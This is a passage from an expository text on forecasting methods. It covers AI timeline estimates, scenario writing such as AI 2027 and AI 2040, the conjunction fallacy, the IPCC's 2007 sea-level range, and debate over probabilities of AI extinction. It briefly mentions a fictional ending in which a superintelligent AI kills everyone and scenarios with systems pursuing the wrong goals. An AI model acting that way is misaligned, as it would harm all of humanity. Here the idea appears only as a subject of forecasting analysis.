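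That last choice is hard to defend, because it in effect assumes that the search will take nearly as much computation as evolution could have done. But it shows how much of the 20% comes from the assumed spread. For someone who has no idea how hard the search will be, the calculation is a reason not to treat human-level AI by 2030 as impossible, but it can't determine whether the probability is nearer 5% or 35%.

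### Biological anchors and long-run growth

Ajeya Cotra had already made a more elaborate forecast based on the brain in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), a draft report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. She used several biological comparisons, or anchors, to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods. One of the smallest anchors was the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. The largest was all the computation nervous systems performed over the course of evolution, which she put at about 10^41 operations. Other anchors combined the brain's size with assumptions about how much data a network of that size would need.

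Cotra weighted the anchors by judgment and projected how fast algorithms and hardware would improve and budgets would grow. She estimated an even chance of transformative AI by about 2050. In 2022 she moved her median to about 2040, partly because she now thought that AI able to speed up AI research would be enough to be transformative. Her estimate of the brain's computing power contributed little to the change.

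David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) fits a superexponential curve to estimates of the world's total output since 10,000 BCE, without using the brain or any data on AI. The causal idea, similar to the one behind the population curve of 1960, is that a richer world can support more inventors, whose inventions make it richer still. Roodman added random shocks that carry over into later years, so the model gives a range of dates for infinite output, with a median of 2047. He took this result as a sign that steady growth is less natural than it looks and that the economy could take off or collapse, not as a literal forecast of infinite output. He also found that output in recent decades had grown more slowly than the model would have predicted.

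In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus tested whether improvements in computing were leading towards a singularity, a point after which growth accelerates without limit. He reasoned that if they were, productivity growth should be speeding up, for example, and the owners of capital should be receiving a rising share of income. Capital's share had risen, but productivity growth was not speeding up, and most of his tests came out negative.

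His data predate the current generation of AI, but anyone can repeat the tests as new figures appear, an advantage over Roodman's single curve. The tests would probably detect a gradual approach, but they would give much less warning if AI suddenly learned to do many new tasks, as Erdil tells forecasters to expect in his March essay.

### The same brain and a later date

Seven weeks after that essay, Erdil (2025) argued in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* against colleagues who expected AI to take over most work within a few years. His median estimate for when remote work would be fully automated was about 20 years away, with around a 30% chance of it happening within ten.

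In March, Erdil had treated the brain's 10^15 operations a second as a requirement that developers already met, because they can run one system at that speed. In April he multiplied the figure by the number of people. He expected AI systems to be no more efficient than brains at first, so taking over people's work would require about as much computing power as their brains have. All human brains perform roughly 10^25 operations a second. At the end of 2024, all the data-centre chips that NVIDIA had sold could perform about 4 × 10^21, the equivalent of four million people. If chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate for 20 years, $10 trillion a year would pay for about ten times the computing power of all human brains.

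Erdil checked this against revenue. People worldwide earn very roughly $20 trillion a year from remote work, and NVIDIA's revenue would reach that level in seven or eight years if it kept growing by the same percentage each year. He thinks a slowdown is more likely. The combined revenue of internet companies doubled every year on average in the 1990s, but its growth slowed tenfold after the crash of 2000.

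Later evidence on this argument is mixed. Erdil supported his claim that AI is no more efficient than people by calculating that each leading chip earned about $10,000 a year, close to the world's output per person, and that this had not risen since ChatGPT's release. Epoch AI's figures show revenue growing threefold a year and chip capacity 2.3-fold, which implies that earnings per chip are now rising by about 30% a year. Erdil also gave only a 10% chance that software alone would make AI progress ten times faster within the decade. METR found that Anthropic's progress nearly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI's use in research, which is some evidence against him but far short of a tenfold acceleration.

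The two essays contradict each other less than they seem to. If each order of magnitude has the same chance, the March calculation reaches 50% only after developers have covered seven and a half to nine and a half of them. At a rate of three orders of magnitude every five or six years, that takes until the late 2030s or early 2040s, not long before the date in the April essay. But in the March essay the search for an algorithm holds AI back, while in the April essay the supply of hardware does. A forecaster who reasons from causes has to decide which obstacle will matter most, and knowing the brain's computing power does not help them decide.

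Reasoning from causes can also lead to less dramatic forecasts than extending trends. Sevilla and Edelman extended Epoch AI's trend lines and arrived at economic growth of 10% a year by 2035. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that AI's abilities are exploding, but argue from how economies grow that the benefits will arrive slowly. They consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline.

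## Writing scenarios and judging them

Growth forecasts like those of Sevilla and Edelman or Moll and Imas leave out intermediate events, such as which jobs would disappear first or how governments would respond. Forecasters use scenarios to explore these questions. Writing a scenario requires putting events in order, which often reveals contradictions that a growth curve would hide.

Suppose Hugh turns his price curve for the household fabricator, which falls smoothly to $31, into a scenario. By 2040 most homes have one, by 2045 most shops have closed, and by 2050 the container ports have closed too. When he writes the chapter on 2050, he has to explain where people get the plastic and metal they print with, a question that didn't come up when he drew the curve. Most of these materials arrive in containers, so he must either keep the ports open or add an earlier step in which cities learn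 to recycle their own.

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes a similar discovery. In a draft scenario, the group wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development before either had a superhuman coder. A robust agreement would need technology for checking that neither side cheated, and much of it did not exist. The group added a crash programme to the scenario to develop this technology, and changed its own policy priorities as a result. The group recommends asking at each step what happens next and whether anyone has a strong reason to act differently. For example, a politician who promises to beat China to AGI would have to write down what the United States would then do with its lead.

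Scenarios can also include events that nobody can measure. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) cites a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in August 2021 that predicted sweeping controls on AI chip exports. Extrapolating from past measurements would not have produced that forecast. The same scenario overestimated how much AI would affect political persuasion, so its successes don't show that the method is reliable.

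Scenario writing began with nuclear war, a subject with almost no data. In the 1950s Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, wrote accounts of how such a war might start and what leaders might do next, and he borrowed the word "scenario" from film. The oil company Shell took up the method around 1970. Its planners, among them Pierre Wack, described a future in which oil-producing countries restricted supply and prices jumped, and in October 1973 Arab producers imposed an embargo. Admirers credit the exercise with helping Shell adapt faster than its rivals. But one success is weak evidence for the method, because people seldom retell the exercises that prepared companies for events that never came.

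### How the AI 2027 team worked

AI 2027 follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as it develops superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the story one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. They then scrapped that draft and repeated the process. The story drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act as governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 people.

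The AI 2027 team first completed the "race" ending, in which a superintelligent AI kills everyone. They then wrote a "slowdown" ending from roughly the same premises to show a more hopeful outcome. Readers therefore shouldn't take the two endings as equally likely, or as the only possibilities.

AI 2027 was named for its authors' mode, the single year they thought most likely for the arrival of AGI. Their medians were somewhat later. A median can fall after the mode because AGI could be delayed by decades but cannot arrive before the forecast is made. Suppose a forecaster in 2025 gives a 10% chance to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, and spreads the other 45% thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, but the median falls in 2029, and the forecast gives an 80% chance that AGI will not arrive in 2027.

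One of the co-authors later gave a more practical reason. When they began writing, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median. He moved it to 2028 when the draft was nearly finished, and changing all the dates would have been a lot of work. Another commenter defended the choice by comparing it to project planning. The known steps might add up to four months, but an experienced manager would allow six because something usually goes wrong. A scenario is like the list of known steps, since its author can't easily write a chapter about an unspecified delay.

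Choosing the mode is reasonable if readers know about it. But a date in a title looks like a forecast, so in November 2025 the authors added a clarifying note to the scenario's opening page.

### AI 2040 and its economics

The AI Futures Project published the sequel, *AI 2040*, in July 2026 and calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments act together to delay it until 2040.

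*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a co-author of AI 2027 who also contributed to the sequel, explains the plan. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down an estimated 98.5% of existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. In the mid-2030s they pause development at AI systems about as capable as the most brilliant people, and use those systems to work out how to make more powerful ones safe. The story assumes that the United States makes only good choices, while other countries follow their own interests and cheat when it benefits them.

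This mixture makes the scenario hard to judge. A consultant the group paid to criticise drafts called it an optimistic forecast, somewhere between a prediction and a recommendation. In the scenario, for instance, people hand considerable power to AI systems in 2040, and he couldn't tell whether the group thought this was the best outcome or only the best realistic one.

The economic assumptions are extreme. The economy roughly doubles every year, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans have paid work. The government supports everyone with a dividend, which *Introducing Plan A* puts at $25,000 a person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035.

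That is a 64-fold rise in two years. An economy that doubles annually would grow only fourfold in that time. Paying $1.6 million to each of 340 million Americans would cost about $540 trillion, more than four times the world's current annual output. According to the essay, the dividend follows the supply of computing power, and the dollar amounts adjust for extreme deflation. This may remove the contradiction, but it also means readers can't compare the $1.6 million with a salary.

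Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, thinks the economic argument "isn't great" even for someone who accepts the technological one. Economists commonly object that bottlenecks, or weak links, would hold growth back. If AI took over four-fifths of all work at no cost, and everyone moved to the remaining fifth, which AI could not do, output could rise at most fivefold. An economy that doubled every year would reach that limit in about two years and four months.

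In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey discusses a model of weak links by the economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti, in which output is about 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Coey notes that little in the model is specific to AI, and that a growth economist would have recognized its basic parts ten years earlier. The model therefore can't rule out a world in which machines do nearly everything, as they do in AI 2040. But that scenario depends on AI and robots removing almost every weak link within a few years, which is a much stronger claim than that AI will be very capable.

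An absurd key premise discredits only the parts of a scenario that depend on it, so Pethokoukis goes too far in suggesting that it is enough to discredit the whole. The plan for tracking chips doesn't depend on how fast the economy grows, but the plan's political appeal does, because *Introducing Plan A* argues that AI will create a surplus large enough to satisfy everyone, including people who want faster progress. A reader who expects growth of 5% should doubt that argument and judge the inspections separately.

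### Why detail misleads

A story with more steps is less likely to come true in full. Suppose Hugh's scenario has five steps: fabricators become cheap, most homes buy one, people print what they used to buy, most shops close, and the ports lose most of their trade. He gives each step an 80% chance, assuming that the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 33%

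With ten such steps it would be 11%. Yet extra steps tend to make a story more convincing, because each event seems to explain the next.

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman showed how strong this effect is. They told 142 students about Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second answer can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it. This error is called the conjunction fallacy.

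Expertise only partly prevented the error. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made it on a version of the question that asked for ratings. Doctors made it 91% of the time on average when they ranked a patient's possible symptoms by likelihood.

In April 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students about events in 1983. Half estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The others estimated the chance of an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. An earthquake in California is only one way such a flood could happen, but the average estimate was 3.1% for the earthquake and flood together and 2.2% for the flood alone.

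That July they put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group gave an average probability of 0.14% that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group gave more than three times that probability, 0.47%, to a more detailed event: a Russian invasion of Poland together with a suspension of relations.

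The forecasting experiments can be read more charitably than the Linda problem. Each person saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. The analysts who read about Poland may have learned of a route to a crisis that the others had overlooked. If so, the others' estimate was too low, and a scenario could improve a forecast by reminding people of a cause. Even then, the combination can't be more likely than the suspension alone, so at least one group's average must have been wrong.

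The question's wording also affects how often people make this mistake. When students chose which statement about Linda to bet $10 on, the error rate fell to 56%. Later research confirmed that people err much less often when they think about numbers of cases instead of probabilities. Hugh could therefore imagine 100 possible futures and count those in which the shops close, then count how many of these also have home fabricators.

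Multiplying the probabilities of a story's steps can also make its outcome look too unlikely. Hugh's 33% is the probability of one complete story. Shops could also close because of cheap deliveries or a long recession, so the chance that they close may be well above 33%. Tversky and Kahneman warn that people who judge by scenarios tend to think a success that needs a series of likely steps is more probable than an equally probable failure that could happen in many unlikely ways. A critic who multiplies the probabilities of the steps in AI 2027 and gets a small number has shown that the exact story is unlikely, but the same outcome could still come about in other ways.

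### Tetlock's scenario exercises

Scenario consultants tell clients that imagining many futures will cure overconfidence. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this claim on political experts (Econlib, 2006). He asked them to work through scenarios for the break-up of Canada and for the Japanese economy, and compared the probabilities they gave before and after.

Before the experts imagined the possible outcomes, their probabilities for all of them added up to about 100%, as they should. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158%. Each outcome had come to seem more likely as the experts imagined it, but they had not lowered their probabilities for the others to compensate. They also raised their probabilities for events that did not happen, so their forecasts became less accurate.

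Specialists in the topic whom Tetlock classed as "foxes", open-minded thinkers who draw on many ideas, were the most prone to the error. Foxes usually forecast better than "hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory, but in this exercise the hedgehogs did better because they dismissed the odd possibilities. Specialist knowledge probably made it easier for the foxes to fill in convincing details.

A forecaster can make the probabilities add up to 100% by dividing each one by their sum. If the sum is 158%, an outcome given 40% falls to about 25%. But the outcomes with the most vivid stories will still have too large a share.

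### The case against storylines

Energy planners had relied on scenarios for decades when Granger Morgan and David Keith criticised the practice in 2008. Analysts typically wrote a few detailed storylines about the world economy and technology, calculated energy use and carbon dioxide emissions for each, and assigned no probabilities. They hoped the storylines would widen people's view of what could happen, but Morgan and Keith argued that they were more likely to narrow it. Details make a storyline seem probable and make it harder to imagine other ways of reaching the same outcome. Users would then treat the few written futures as the full range.

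There was reason to worry about narrow ranges, since past projections of energy use had been systematically overconfident. Morgan's *Uncertainty in Global and Regional Emissions from the Energy System* gives the example of when China's energy use would pass that of the United States. Successive American government projections moved the date steadily closer, and China passed the United States even sooner than projected.

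Scenarios can lead people to consider too few possibilities, as Morgan and Keith feared, or to take too many seriously, as Tetlock's experts did. People may neglect everything else after reading one or two detailed stories, or overrate each story in turn when a consultant leads them through many. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) notes that people are more likely to cling to an initial estimate when they plan around a single scenario.

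Morgan also explains why a storyline can't have a useful probability. A scenario with exact figures for electricity sales and prices in every year describes only one possible future, and the chance that events will follow it exactly is practically zero. Forecasters can give useful probabilities only to groups of futures, such as all those in which sales at least double. He also recommends using simpler models for more distant years, ending with little more than the limits that physics imposes, whereas many scenarios become more detailed as they approach their climax, where the author knows least.

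The usual reply is that scenarios are for preparing, not for assigning probabilities. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* argues that neither expertise nor forecasting methods give reliable predictions about AI, so planners should test their strategies against several plausible futures. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) takes this approach with five futures, ranging from "Slow Burn", in which AI progress slows, to "Take-Off", in which it accelerates and systems that pursue the wrong goals pose severe risks. The scenarios are meant for testing policies, and assessing their likelihood is outside the report's scope.

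The office's method helps guard against relying on one appealing story. For its first set of scenarios, it identified five important uncertainties, such as how capable and how safe AI would be, and described two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. Staff removed those that made no sense, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. The 2026 edition split one uncertainty in two to separate how widely people use AI from what happens to their jobs.

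This reply works well when a policy is cheap or fails in every scenario. If a hospital's plan for AI assumes that the internet never goes down, managers can fix it without knowing the chance of a cyberattack. The reply works less well for a finance minister choosing between expensive preparations, such as retraining workers for "Slow Burn" or building defences against "Take-Off", who needs some idea of how likely each scenario is. If the office gives no probabilities, the minister will probably supply them, perhaps by treating the five scenarios as equally likely. Such probabilities wouldn't have a clear meaning, because the office says that the scenarios overlap and that the real future will contain elements of each.

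### A procedure for writing and judging scenarios

Hugh could use scenarios without relying on their persuasiveness by starting with a measurable outcome, such as shops losing more than half of their 2026 floor space by 2040. He could then write several short scenarios in which different causes lead to that outcome.

| Scenario | Step that rests on data | Step that rests on judgment | Early sign by 2031 |
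|---|---|---|---|
| Homes print their own goods | The price of fabricators halves every five years | People would rather print things than buy them | Homes with a fabricator buy far fewer household goods |
| Warehouses print goods and deliver them | Online sales have grown for years | Delivery becomes cheap enough for small items | Companies buy more fabricators than households do |
| Towns lose their customers | Birth rates have fallen | Those who remain can't support the shops | Shops close first in shrinking towns, with or without fabricators |

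The scenarios need different causes, because three versions of the home-printing story would all include its weakest step. Scenarios from different organisations may also be less independent than they look. The think tank CFG, for example, consulted outside experts on its AI scenarios but also sought informal feedback from other scenario projects, including AI 2027.

Marking which steps rest on data helps because every sentence in a story sounds equally certain. As the AI Futures Project admits, it is awkward to write that something happens "with 38% probability" in the middle of a narrative, and readers can't see which details the rest depends on. AI 2027 put some of this information in footnotes and supplements, but readers are less likely to overlook a column in a table.

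Next, Hugh gives probabilities to outcomes that can't overlap and together cover every possibility. He might put 15% on shops losing more than half their floor space, 45% on a loss of between a tenth and a half, and 40% on a smaller loss or a gain. These add up to 100%, so he has avoided the error that Tetlock's experts made. He can check the 15% by asking how much of it comes from each main cause. If he puts 5% on home printing, 4% on warehouses and 2% on shrinking towns, the other 4% is his guess for causes he hasn't thought of, which is more honest than leaving no room for them.

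Finally, he writes down the early signs before looking for them. The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* (2026) does something similar for the next 36 months. It weighs three projections of AI progress and monitors the news for signals, using AI to find and summarise them and experts to review the results. It warns that it may miss some developments.

A sign is useful if it is much more likely under one scenario than under another. Suppose Hugh thinks there is a 60% chance that companies will buy more fabricators than households do by 2031 if warehouses are going to replace the shops, but only a 20% chance if home printing is. He started with 4% for warehouses and 5% for home printing. If he sees the sign, he multiplies 4 by 0.6 and 5 by 0.2, which gives 2.4 and 1. If one of these two scenarios is right, the chance that it is warehouses has risen from 44% to about 71%. He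 would learn much less from a further fall in the price of fabricators, because he would expect it in both scenarios, although it might feel like confirmation of his original story.

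## How risks without numbers come to be counted as zero

Hugh could set aside 4% for causes of shop closures he hadn't thought of, because he could compare it with his figures for the main causes. He has no such figures for the untraceable printed weapon, so it won't appear in his forecasts, and a minister may decide there is nothing to prepare for.

The general argument has three premises and a conclusion:

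1. The range in a forecast covers only what the forecaster's model includes.
2. Forecasters leave out risks for which they have no data or tested model.
3. Readers take the published range for the whole range of what could happen.
4. Therefore, decisions based on the forecast give those risks no weight.

Premise 1 is true almost by definition. Premises 2 and 3 are factual claims about how forecasters and readers behave, so they may be true in some fields and not in others. The conclusion follows only for readers who have no other source of information about the omitted risks. Whether such decisions are wrong is a separate question, because ignoring a risk is a mistake only if the risk deserves some weight, and that depends on how likely and how bad it is.

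### How readers treat what is missing

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people notice gaps in a list of risks. They used a diagram that sorts the reasons a car might fail to start into branches. One group of mechanics saw seven branches, including the ignition system, vandalism and "all other problems", and estimated how many of 100 failures belonged to each. Another group saw the diagram with three branches missing. This group should have moved the missing failures to "all other problems", but people were "quite insensitive to what had been left out".

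The mechanics received no warning that anything was missing. Forecasters often mention what they have left out, but they do it in words, next to a range in numbers. *Does counting change what counts* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 experiments, with more than 23,000 people, on choices where only some of the information is in numbers. In one, people chose between a cheap hotel and a better but more expensive one. When they saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as rows of cash symbols, 52% chose the better hotel. When they saw the prices as numbers and the ratings as stars, only 33% did. The same pattern appeared in choices between job candidates, public works projects and charities, some of them with real money at stake.

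These results support a weaker version of premise 3. People gave less weight to things without a number, but they didn't ignore them. If a forecaster describes a risk only in words, people will probably give it too little weight. They may give no weight at all to a risk the forecaster never mentions.

### The sea-level range of 2007

In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, projected how far the sea would rise between the end of the 20th century and the 2090s. A table in the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* gives a range for each of six emissions scenarios, and people quoted the span from the bottom of the lowest range to the top of the highest, which was 18 to 59 centimetres.

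The difficulty was ice flow. Glaciers at the edges of Greenland and Antarctica had sped up, partly because floating ice shelves that had held them back had broken away. The IPCC (2007) acknowledged that models of the key processes did not yet exist. For its table, it assumed that the extra ice would keep reaching the sea at the average rate of 1993 to 2003. In *The IPCC sea level numbers*, the oceanographer Stefan Rahmstorf (2007) listed the best estimates for the warmest scenario.

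| Source of the rise | Centimetres by 2095 |
|---|---|
| Water expanding as it warms | 28 |
| Melting glaciers outside Greenland and Antarctica | 12 |
| Melting minus snowfall on the two ice sheets | −3 |
| Faster ice flow, held at its recent rate | 3 |
| Total | 40 |

The two ice sheets therefore added nothing overall, although Greenland alone holds enough ice to raise the sea by about 7 metres.

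The IPCC disclosed the omission in the column heading, "Model-based range excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". In the text below, it explained that if the ice-flow contribution grew in step with temperature, the upper ends of the ranges would rise by 10 to 20 centimetres, and that "larger values cannot be excluded". In the full report, it also considered that the recent acceleration might be temporary, which would lower the projections by 2 centimetres. It said it could not assess how likely these alternatives were.

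Many readers missed or ignored the caveat. According to Rahmstorf, some articles announced that the IPCC had cut its upper limit from the 88 centimetres of its 2001 report to 59. But the 88 included an allowance for uncertainty about ice on land, and without it the 2001 limit was 70. Moving the end date from 2100 to 2095 lowers that to 65, and using the narrower 90% range of the 2007 report lowers it to about 62. On a like-for-like basis, then, the limit fell by about 3 centimetres rather than 29. Even Grist, an environmental magazine, reported that the IPCC had lowered the limit by understanding some uncertainties better, and mentioned the caveat afterwards. In *Critique of "A Semi-Empirical Approach to Projecting Future Sea-Level Rise" by Rahmstorf*, the blogger Moriarty (2007) called Rahmstorf's own projections, which went up to 140 centimetres, extreme partly because they went so far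 beyond the IPCC's 59.

The German delegation, which included Rahmstorf, had proposed removing the ice-flow guess from the table and discussing it only in the text. The numbers would have been slightly lower, but readers would have known exactly what they covered. The proposal received no support, partly because the IPCC's authors could not recalculate the ranges quickly.

Researchers then disputed whether the caveat was enough. In *The Limits of Consensus*, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) argued that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus had anchored policymakers to the expected outcomes, when they also needed to understand the extremes. In a letter, *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), IPCC authors called several of the paper's statements misleading and pointed to the warnings in the text. Oppenheimer and colleagues (2008) answered in *Response* that numbers grab readers' attention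 while "qualifications are often ignored", and that people frequently cited the 59 centimetres without any. The report did contain the warnings, as the IPCC authors said, but Oppenheimer and colleagues better described how people read it.

Later assessments were more open about the gap. By the end of 2007, the IPCC's *Projected climate change and its impacts* stated that the upper values were "not to be considered upper bounds". GRID-Arendal's *Projected sea-level rise for the 21st century* redrew the ranges as dark bars and added a lighter section on top for the poorly quantified ice loss. RealClimate (2010), a blog by climate scientists, listed four broad assessments that had since concluded that seas could rise more than one metre by 2100. The IPCC included an estimate for rapid ice flow in its 2013 report, and in 2021 it also showed higher figures for processes in which it had low confidence.

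One of the four assessments came from the Dutch Delta Commission, which advised a country with much of its land below sea level. Within about a year, it considered sea-level rises of more than 59 centimetres. The case therefore supports premise 3 for newspapers and casual readers, but it counts against the conclusion for planners who have much to lose and can pay for their own experts.

### Erring on the side of least drama

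Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argue in *Climate change prediction* that forecasters leave out alarming possibilities more often than reassuring ones, so the errors are unlikely to cancel out. They think scientists demand more evidence for a dramatic conclusion than for a dull one because their profession values restraint and distrusts emotion. They call this "erring on the side of least drama".

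Some of the evidence comes from checks on old projections. In 2001, for example, the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Arctic sea ice shrank faster in summer than the models had projected. Permafrost contains about twice as much carbon as the atmosphere, yet none of the IPCC's projections had allowed for the carbon it would release as it thawed.

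Brysse and colleagues think scientists also fear being accused of crying wolf. In 1992 NASA warned that an ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The chemistry was sound, but the late winter was unusually warm and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman said the agency would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". In a 2009 interview, Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, suggested that for many climate scenarios the scientists' best guesses were worse than those the IPCC published.

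Brysse and colleagues identify four options that the IPCC had for its 2007 sea-level range. It could have used the existing ice models with a warning, presented several rough estimates side by side, labelled its figures a probable lower bound, or held ice flow constant. It held ice flow constant, which gave a less alarming result than the alternatives. Brysse and colleagues say that, in general, refusing to give any estimate might be "the ultimate version of under-prediction".

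The evidence that scientists lean towards caution is reasonable but thin. Brysse and colleagues rely on a few comparisons, some of which share much of their sea-level data. Warming since 1990 was within the range that the IPCC projected in 2001, and the IPCC's first report, in 1990, overestimated both warming and sea-level rise. Brysse and colleagues suggest scientists' professional culture as a plausible explanation, but they can't distinguish it from simpler ones, such as missing physics in the models. Nobody will know until the 2090s whether the 2007 range was too low.

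The economist Robert Pindyck found a related problem in the models of climate and the economy that governments use to estimate the harm from each tonne of carbon dioxide. He argued in 2013 that these models are useless for assessing a climate catastrophe, although the chance of one matters most in deciding how much to spend on prevention. Modellers typically assume that economic losses grow smoothly with temperature. If losses rise with the square of the warming, a formula that gives a 2% loss at 3 degrees gives about 8% at 6 degrees. No economy has experienced 6 degrees of warming, so no data support the 8% figure.

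This kind of gap is harder to spot than the one in the sea-level table because the model produces a number for extreme warming. Pindyck proposed identifying plausible catastrophes, giving them rough probabilities that a range of economists and climate scientists would accept, and calculating how much it would be worth paying to avoid them. He acknowledged that these probabilities would be subjective.

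### The case against a number for extinction

Narayanan and Kapoor object to this kind of remedy when the catastrophe is human extinction caused by AI. They make their full case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, first published in 2024. They argue that a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic with past cases, theory or personal judgment, and that all three fail in this case.

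Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, whom statisticians call a reference class. For AI, people have proposed using the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't infer from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

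Theory can help make up for missing data on asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and physics relates an impact's energy to its frequency and the damage it would do, so they can estimate the risk from an asteroid larger than any on record. The dangers of AI depend on research and politics, for which no comparable equations exist. Some forecasters compare AI's computing power with the brain's, but even a perfect comparison would not show whether people could keep control of AI.

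The remaining option is to rely on judgment. In a months-long 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and superforecasters, people with top tournament records, for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave close to zero. The participants' written reasons contained ordinary speculation and no quantitative models. Their records on other questions don't settle who is right, partly because greatly overestimating rare events barely worsens a forecaster's score.

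Narayanan and Kapoor think publishing such guesses does harm. Policymakers may treat a number as a measurement because it seems to come from a method, and they may interpret the same number in very different ways. Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the risk at only 15%. A government that restricts what people may do, for instance by banning the open release of AI models, owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, which a forecaster's hunch does not provide.

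They reissued the essay in October 2026 with a new preface that limits the claim. They argue that probabilities of extinction from AI, unlike almost all other quantitative forecasts, do not come from a validated model or method. They think numbers usually improve forecasts, and they don't accuse forecasters of wanting to mislead. Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute on a long-running panel of experts.

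This is a convincing objection to treating 3% as a finding. Chang and colleagues' experiments strengthen it, since people who give extra weight to numbers will do so whether or not that weight is justified. The objection also shows that premise 2 often fails for AI, because many forecasters publish a probability of extinction. A policymaker can therefore give the risk too much weight as well as too little.

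Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Brysse and colleagues describe the opposite bias among climate scientists. Both accounts are plausible, but neither gives the size of the bias, so a forecaster can't use them to correct a figure.

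### Whether a blank is a zero

Refusing to give a risk a probability has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero when officials add up only the costs and benefits that have numbers, even though the two are logically different. Suppose a register of fabricator owners would cost $50 million and save $30 million by making it easier to recall faulty machines. It might also prevent an assassination with a printed weapon, but nobody has a probability for that. An official who counts only the dollar figures finds a loss of $20 million and rejects the register, as if the probability were zero.

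The official could instead work out how likely the missing benefit would have to be. If an assassination would do $10 billion of harm, the register breaks even when it lowers the chance of one by

$20 million / $10 billion = 0.2 percentage points

The official still has to judge whether the register would achieve that, but this is easier than estimating the probability itself.

When applied to extinction, this method runs into a problem that Narayanan and Kapoor compare to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God. Suppose a policy costs $1 trillion and might prevent a disaster that kills a billion people. If officials value each life at $10 million, the policy pays for itself by lowering the probability of the disaster by 0.01 percentage points. Nobody can tell a reduction of that size from one a hundred times smaller. Counting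 future generations would shrink the required reduction so much that almost any guess would justify almost any expense.

Narayanan and Kapoor propose that governments choose policies that suit a wide range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. This is sensible for cheap measures with several benefits. But a policy whose only benefit is a lower risk of extinction does no good if that risk is negligible, so their rule always rejects it, just as assuming a probability of zero would.

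A commenter on the essay made much the same point, asking whether policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. The commenter added that someone who distrusts all estimates of the risk can't confidently claim, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that restricting AI development would probably increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor promised to defend that claim in a later essay, but it needs evidence of its own.

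The lack of a reference class or theory undermines confident low estimates just as much as high ones. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million has no better data than someone who puts it at 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that forecasters may also underestimate the risk, but they set this aside because campaigners use the high estimates to justify limits on freedom. They think whoever wants the limits has to prove the case. They would apply the same scrutiny to anyone who proposed restrictions based on a low estimate.

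That is a reasonable principle about who should justify coercion, but it is not evidence that the risk is small. It also treats leaving developers alone as neutral. If AI is dangerous, a government that does nothing lets a few companies impose the danger on everyone else, which also needs to be justified.

Another reader noted that officials need to know how much a policy would change the risk, which they can't learn from a single probability of extinction. The chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity may be close to zero because people would try to deflect it, but that is no reason to stop preparing to deflect one.

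### How strong the evidence has to be

Some people would dismiss the risk without any of this reasoning, because the idea sounds too wild. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), tries to turn that reaction into an argument. He suggests that a claim sounds wild when some simple way of looking at it makes it very unlikely. For example, most start-ups never become the next Google, so a founder who expects theirs to needs strong evidence. The simple view gives a starting probability, and the burden of proof is the evidence needed to move from that probability to the forecast.

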